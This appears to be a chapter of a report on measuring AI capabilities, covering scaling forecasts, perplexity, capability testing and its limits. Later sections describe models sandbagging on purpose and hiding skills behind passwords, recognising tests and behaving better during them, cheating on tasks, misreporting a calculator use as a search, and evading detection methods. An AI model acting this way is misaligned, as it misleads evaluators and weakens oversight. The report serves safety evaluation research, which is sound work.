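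### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes how loss can fall predictably as models get larger while performance on a specific task jumps abruptly. One example is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The loss of the same models declined along an ordinary scaling curve.

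*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. It calls these abilities emergent and says nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. If this is true of dangerous abilities, a developer could measure a skill at zero through many checkpoints and then find it fully formed at the next.

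*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. A model that answers 4,579 when the sum is 4,578 scores zero, as it would for any other wrong answer. With partial credit for each correct digit, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores improved gradually with size. Larger test sets also showed that small models whose accuracy had looked like zero were slightly better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

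The paper persuaded many researchers that emergence was an illusion, but it shows only that a sudden rise in a test score need not come from a sudden change in the model. Some abilities may still develop abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Interpretability researchers have also found small networks whose test accuracy rises abruptly long after they have memorised their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking.

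For monitoring, whether a sudden jump in capability is "real" matters less than whether something measurable changes before it. All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right choice, because a cyberattack, for example, usually fails if one command is wrong.

### A task with 30 steps

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, the model must get every one right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is p^30.

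| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task | Chance that 100 attempts include at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.90 | about 4% | 99% |
| 0.95 | about 21% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | about 74% | nearly 100% |

Accuracy on each step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while success on the whole task rises about 600-fold. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times on the weakest model would most likely see no successes and record that the ability was absent. Scoring each step instead would show that the model was already right four times in five, and would let the tester track its improvement from there.

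Even then, a small error in the estimated per-step accuracy can greatly change the forecast. If the tester expects the next model to have a per-step accuracy of 0.97, give or take 0.02, its chance of completing all 30 steps could be anywhere from 21% to 74%. Real agents are even harder to forecast because their steps are not independent. An agent that checks its work may recover from a mistake, so its success rate can be far higher than p^30, but an early misunderstanding can ruin every later step.

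Measuring steps also requires someone to choose the task, divide it up and find a way to score the parts. Schaeffer and colleagues could show that arithmetic had improved gradually because everyone already knew that arithmetic was the ability in question. If nobody has thought of an ability, there is no curve to extrapolate, even if the ability improves smoothly. Saved checkpoints help a little, because once a surprising skill appears, the developer can measure it in earlier checkpoints and forecast how it will develop, but this doesn't predict the skill's first appearance.

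### How accurate the forecasts are

The most careful published forecasts work in two stages. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) used a "ladder" of small models to predict the test accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights. It used model size and quantity of training data to predict the loss on a test's correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. The predictions came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. Scores on tests with larger errors tended to fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next.

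A model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. As a model improves, the probability it gives to the right answer rises predictably. But whether it picks that answer also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer, which can rise too. Forecasting accuracy well therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

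Bhagia and colleagues chose tests on which forecasting was reasonably likely to work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed a wider range of existing results and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely change the pattern.

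Forecasters can also ignore the training run and extrapolate from existing models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, after testing six methods on 38 past models. They predicted that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat high but useful.

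Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this sort of extrapolation more systematically. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four capability measures, checked each curve against the following months, and repeated this as the data grew. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Forecasters also could not have used the two-line curve until reasoning models arrived, because the models of early 2024 gave no reason to add a second line.

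These studies support moderate confidence in predictions of performance on familiar tests when the increase in scale is modest and models are built in much the same way as their predecessors. Dangerous abilities are harder to predict because they tend to involve long tasks, which small models nearly always fail, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

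Since loss is much easier to predict than test scores, some researchers would like to use it as a measure of capability in its own right. They often quote it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = e^L

Log-perplexity is the same as the loss, so a loss of 0.60 gives a perplexity of 1.82, and a loss of 0.55 gives 1.73. A perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. If a model gave the right tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.61 and the perplexity 1.84.

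Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one; at a loss of 0.60 nats, a token takes about 0.87 bits on average. To keep compressing text better, a model has to learn whatever makes the text predictable, which eventually includes the reasoning behind it. For example, the last line of a calculation is easy to predict only for someone who can do the calculation. Pachocki argues that developers should compare their models on perplexity and use it in shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures as a start.

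Perplexity has practical advantages too. A fixed set of test questions stops being informative once models answer nearly all of them, but better models can keep lowering the loss until it reaches its lowest achievable value. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can also be measured during training, before anyone has built the model into an agent.

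*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which come from a fixed set of held-out code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.69 for GPT-3.5, 2.14 for the model at 0.76, and 2 for the range where OpenAI expects further abilities.

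The scaling law does not predict what "transformative" will mean at 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched breakthroughs in mathematics to 0.76 after they had happened. Developers could perhaps calibrate the scale this way as models pass each point, but they would have less evidence than doctors had when learning which body temperatures are dangerous. Doctors had many patients at each temperature, whereas the first model to reach a new loss has no others at that loss to compare it with.

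### The break in the trend

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's numbers for METR, plotting 13 models by release date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until the breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and under eleven months at the new one. The multiple depends on the choice of curve. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

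The acceleration is consistent with scaling laws, which describe how loss responds to more resources when the training method stays the same. Under a fixed method, each further hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before. A steeper fall therefore implies that OpenAI improved its methods, increased its computing unusually fast, or did both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with computing on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI's own forecast from small runs with the new method could have been accurate, but an outsider who extended the old line from February to November 2026 would have been off by about 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

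gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, thinks the break has a mundane cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with computing to spare. On this view the steep part is largely a matter of catching up, and it need not continue. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. A handful of models released over nine months can't distinguish a burst of catching up from a lasting change of pace. If the recent rate did continue, a model at 0.76 would be followed by one at 0.70 in less than five months.

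Part of the pattern might also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model's loss per token will rise from 0.90 to 1.00 even if it predicts the text exactly as well as before, because each token carries more of the text. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change may hide some progress in the flat years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a different concern, that newer models train on more code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the graph's shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

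Differences in training data make it hard to compare models by their loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on public datasets from different years. They ruled out using loss on a fixed text, because a model whose training data resemble that text will predict it better without necessarily being more capable. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, and found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their training runs were tiny by frontier standards. Still, if data are the larger source of progress in pretraining, developers make the most progress there by changing the same thing that makes losses hard to compare.

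Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026, using its own text and units, so only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than in earlier years. The speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

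### What happens after pretraining

A model's pretraining loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this the main point of its reply to Pachocki. Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to relying on it to limit the most capable systems because so much of their ability develops after pretraining.

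His evidence includes OpenAI's own models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, on a scale where GPT-5 is at 150. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
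| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A lower bound is less useful for safety, because determining whether a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound.

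Extra computing while a model is running can also add ability without changing its weights. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and a program can check each answer, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one correct answer 92% of the time. A long chain of thought also uses extra computing, which lets the model try an approach, find an error and start again. According to overfeed.news' summary, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Tools can add ability without changing the loss, too. A model will write better programs if it can run its code and use the error messages, but its loss will be the same as without them.

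Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve at a constant loss, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each underlying base model's perplexity on text written after its training data ended, adjusted for tokenizer differences, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the ECI score from log-perplexity and release date. With perplexity held constant, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web pages and miscellaneous text, which is some reassurance about Ord's worry.

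The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the models Ivanov included. That figure doesn't measure how well the formula would forecast scores for new models, and he doubts that the result carries over reliably to closed frontier models. Even so, the estimate suggests that perplexity captures roughly half of what has been going on.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Monitoring only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the same time. In a note of December 5 that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that models also differ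 in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on better pretraining in different proportions over the years.

Measurements from reinforcement learning may also be predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how results improve with computing. The success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training method, and the early part of a very large run predicted the rest well. However, the held-out problems resembled the training problems, so a curve for mathematics does not directly show what else the model is learning to do.

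Loss is also easy to manipulate once something depends on it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it assigns zero probability to a token that occurs there, but it could still be highly capable. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news article, Kaplan likewise objects that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. He adds that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

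A developer that honestly monitors its own loss to predict capabilities avoids both of these objections, but it still has to deal with the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan would keep publishing loss and add three measurements: a capability score taken after post-training, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two require testing the trained model, and the third requires examining how the developer's staff use it.

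## What capability tests can and cannot show

A capability test directly measures whether a model can carry out a particular task, while a training curve gives only indirect evidence. Developers and governments care most about dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. One success is enough to prove a capability, but a model may fail many times at a task it can do, so the value of a low score depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

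### Building and running a test

Testers usually start with a way someone could cause serious harm and work out which skills it would require. They can't stage the whole act, so they test parts of it or harmless substitutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work with more than 30 leading systems, describes several types of test. The simplest are sets of questions and "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. In longer written tasks, the model produces instructions for a laboratory procedure and a grader marks them out of ten. A mark below five means something essential is missing. AISI tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the marking. Agent tasks put the model in a realistic simulated environment, such as a computer network, and let it decide what steps to take.

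A test score means little without a comparison. Biology experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 50% is well ahead of them. Studies with human volunteers more directly measure how much a model helps people, which is the actual worry. AISI found that for people without a scientific background, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

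To run an agent test, engineers put a copy of the model in a sandbox, connect it to a scaffold with suitable tools, and set a limit on time or tokens. A program or an expert then checks the result. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

Testing a checkpoint is much like testing a finished model, except that a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can only continue text. Testers have to show it worked examples or give it some quick post-training first, and if they do this badly, the score will be too low. A finished model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, so testers often prefer a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

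Successes also need checking, because an agent that cheats on a task shows some skill, but not the one the test was meant to measure. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Why a score is a lower bound

A genuine success on a test shows what a model can achieve with one set of prompts, tools and limits. Another tester may get better results from the same weights, so the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

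AISI's report measures how much more a model can do with a better scaffold. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so tests that used only a basic scaffold gave results about a generation behind. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less important or scores are now too close to the maximum to rise much further.

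*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports much smaller effects from moving METR's tests from its own software to a framework made by AISI. Of five models, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, and the differences almost vanished on an enlarged set of tasks. The two findings are compatible because METR compared two competent general-purpose setups, whereas AISI compared a basic setup with the best one available. A determined effort to improve a scaffold can change results a lot, even though swapping one ordinary scaffold for another may change little.

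ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles in which a system has to discover the rules for itself, is a more recent example. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified both scores. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, but the adapted setup is more informative for judging danger because criminals and product teams will adapt their setups too. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but if it did, a safety team relying on the standard setup would have underestimated the model by about 30 points.

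A developer can allow for this by acting before a score reaches the level it considers dangerous. Suppose it would be dangerous for a model to complete a certain attack half the time, and the developer thinks that better tools could multiply the odds of success by four. A 20% success rate is odds of 1 to 4, which better tools could raise to 1 to 1, or 50%, so the developer should act at 20%. The multiplier is hard to choose because it has to cover scaffolds that nobody has built yet. With a closed model, the developer can retest as tools improve and restrict access if necessary. Once it releases the weights, other people can add tools and training for years, and the developer can't take the model back. AISI warns that its results may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

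### How often to test

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so the standard score rose by about 70 points in eight months. A tester who ran the benchmark in March and not again for a year would have missed the entire rise while it was happening.

We can turn this into a rough rule by assuming that scores follow the S-shaped curve used in psychological testing and that progress is steady. We can then calculate the speed of progress from the rise from 1% to 70.3%. The table shows the score we would expect on the next test if the last score was 5%. The right-hand column instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

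| Time between tests | Next score, if the last was 5% | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 29% | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 76% | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 99% | 10 times |

These figures are only illustrative. Two points can't confirm the shape of a curve, and ARC-AGI-3 scores may have risen unusually fast because the test drew developers' attention. Still, the figures suggest that testing a fast-improving skill once a year is close to useless, and that even testing every six months could miss the whole period in which a developer might have prepared.

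Testing on a fixed schedule also works poorly inside a company, where a model may change more in one week of reinforcement learning than in the month before. It would make more sense to test whenever the loss or the training reward has moved by a set amount. Those measurements show that the model has changed since its last test, though not which skill has improved.

Outside testers have often seen a model only at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is already using the model internally. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has moved one of its own checks earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that models of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before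 staff can use them.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it. It can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. OpenAI's models have reached 100% on an adapted version of ARC-AGI-3, so that version can't measure any further progress they make. The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but METR's experience shows that this becomes expensive.

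METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express AI capability in units that people can understand. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks about eight times. It then fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon for more reliable success is much shorter. With β = 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about one hour. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, since an agent may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert five hours.

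By January 2026, METR's set contained 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, so its results were imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month later, and Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could no longer tell whether the model could do most of a day's work or more than a week's.

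Long tasks are slow to add to a test because people have to do them first to measure how long they take. Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each and three people to attempt every one. That would take 3,600 hours of expert work, nearly two years for one full-time employee, before any model was tested. Some attempts would fail and give no completion time. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would go from 20 hours to 40 in less than four months, quite possibly before the tasks were ready.

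METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that progress slowed, because the tasks changed and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. Even after a smaller change in January, when METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

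Several people have checked how much the results depend on METR's choices. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and noted that the choice of analysis mattered more as the tasks saturated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level, but safety decisions normally depend on whether a model has crossed a particular level.

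The time a task takes humans may not be the right scale for how difficult it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and half-hour tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid growth on METR's graph could partly reflect models moving through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

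Other skills are hard to score however long the task is. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these need human judges and are slow to repeat, so frequent testing will tend to focus on work that a program can score.

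In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in practice. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and staff using a model for everyday work aren't trying to find its limits. But Naam's figures are a good reason to be careful about what the lower bound covers. A success proves that the model can do the test task, but the model may not be able to do the messier real task that the test stands for.

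### Rare failures

Many safety tests look for bad behaviour instead of skill. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes these as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and adds that a claim about safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Even a sound evaluation has trouble detecting rare behaviour.

The 3/n limit on a model's success rate after n failed attempts also applies to bad behaviour: after 3,000 clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Ruling out a failure that happens once in ten million uses would take about 30 million clean trials, or more than 3,000 years of running time if each trial were an hour of agent work. For short tests, the limit is very loose. AISI usually allows ten attempts at a task, and ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

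Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario. The tester has learned a good deal about those 30 situations but has only 30 independent observations of situations in general, so the limit is about 10% of situations rather than 0.1%. Missed failures also raise the limit, which doubles to 6/n if the grader notices only half of all failures.

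The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which may not hold for new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for very long tasks had failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and then restored limited access.

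### Models that underperform on purpose

The calculations so far assume that a model tries equally hard in every trial. Sandbagging breaks this assumption, and running more trials doesn't help, because the model can hide a skill in all of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI formed two teams of three or four people. The red team made five models from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the hidden ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team could give them harmless quirks to confuse the investigators. The investigators, called the blue team, then had to say which models were sandbagging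 and on which tests.

The blue team spent 160 working hours on the first phase, in which it could question the models and examine their activations but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

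AISI counts ten detection methods in the study. The teams tried some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers, so those results are weaker evidence.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed a sandbagger and cast suspicion on honest models |
| Prompting the model to do its best | Unreliable |
| Posing as different kinds of user | No promise, tried after the game |
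| Probes for deception (small classifiers that read a property from the activations) | Picked out one sandbagger on many tests, with false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | Some promise after the game |
| Sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into simpler parts) | Some promise after the game |
| Fuzzing (adding noise inside the network) | Some promise after the game |
| Training on correct answers to the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but also improved some honest models |
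| Training on correct answers to other tests | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Ineffective |

Training on the same test needed only one correct example. It was an imperfect detector, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too and were wrongly flagged. But a developer can find out what a model can do without settling whether it was sandbagging, by training it briefly on examples of the task and recording the higher score. Taylor, Black and colleagues recommend this for now. The method requires permission to train the model, which outside testers with ordinary access don't have, and at least one correct example, which may be hard to get for a task at the edge of human ability.

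The experiment was small, with one blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice round. It's also unclear whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to find. A model that underperformed by its own choice might reveal this in its chain of thought, which these models had no need to do. But it might also resist training in a way that a model with a password does not. AISI's trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, found that some models could sandbag when asked to, but found no evidence that any had attempted it spontaneously.

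Testers of current models therefore combine several kinds of evidence. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and had OpenAI complete a checklist about how it had trained and handled the model. METR concluded that strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, was unlikely. That conclusion would be harder to reach for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI acknowledges, based on adversarial tests, that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it sandbagged covertly.

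### Models that recognise a test

Even a model that isn't hiding a skill may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for tests of propensity. If a model knows it is taking a mathematics test and still does its best, the test will measure its ability accurately. But suppose a model would break a rule in 1% of real cases, never breaks it when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.05%, one twentieth of the real rate, and running the test more times won't correct the error.

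OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of the wider question of whether results from a fixed set of tests hold outside them. It combines such tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment run in advance, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for bad behaviour.

Deployment simulation is the most direct way to make tests look less artificial. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, then removes the older model's reply and any information that identifies the users. The new model writes its own reply, and automatic graders check it for bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations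 came from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was almost 100%.

OpenAI used the simulations to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release, and for GPT-5.4 it registered the predictions beforehand. Across the models it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. The simulations would also have revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, a behaviour nobody had written a test for.

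Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change, and rerunning their commands on live systems could cause damage. OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and records of earlier tool calls. A program built to tell simulated sessions from real ones ended up doing little better than guessing. In September 2026, OpenAI applied the method to more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as the model before it.

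Outsiders can use a less accurate version of OpenAI's method. OpenAI tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on its own recent data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to notice a large change in a model's behaviour without the developer's private records.

OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also reuses conversations with an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things. Some of the graders rely on the chain of thought, so the method will become less effective if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Ordinary users rarely push a model to its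 limits, so finding dangerous capabilities still requires deliberate attempts to elicit them rather than a realistic sample of requests.

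## Experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning

When a coding agent edits a test so that its program passes, it may be fixing a real error in the test or it may be cheating, and the edit looks the same either way. A monitor that also reads the agent's chain of thought can often distinguish the two, because reasoning models tend to write down what they are trying to do. Experiments in 2025 found that this kind of monitoring worked well. In 2026, OpenAI and AISI both found that it was becoming less reliable on the newest models.

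### Why models write down their reasoning

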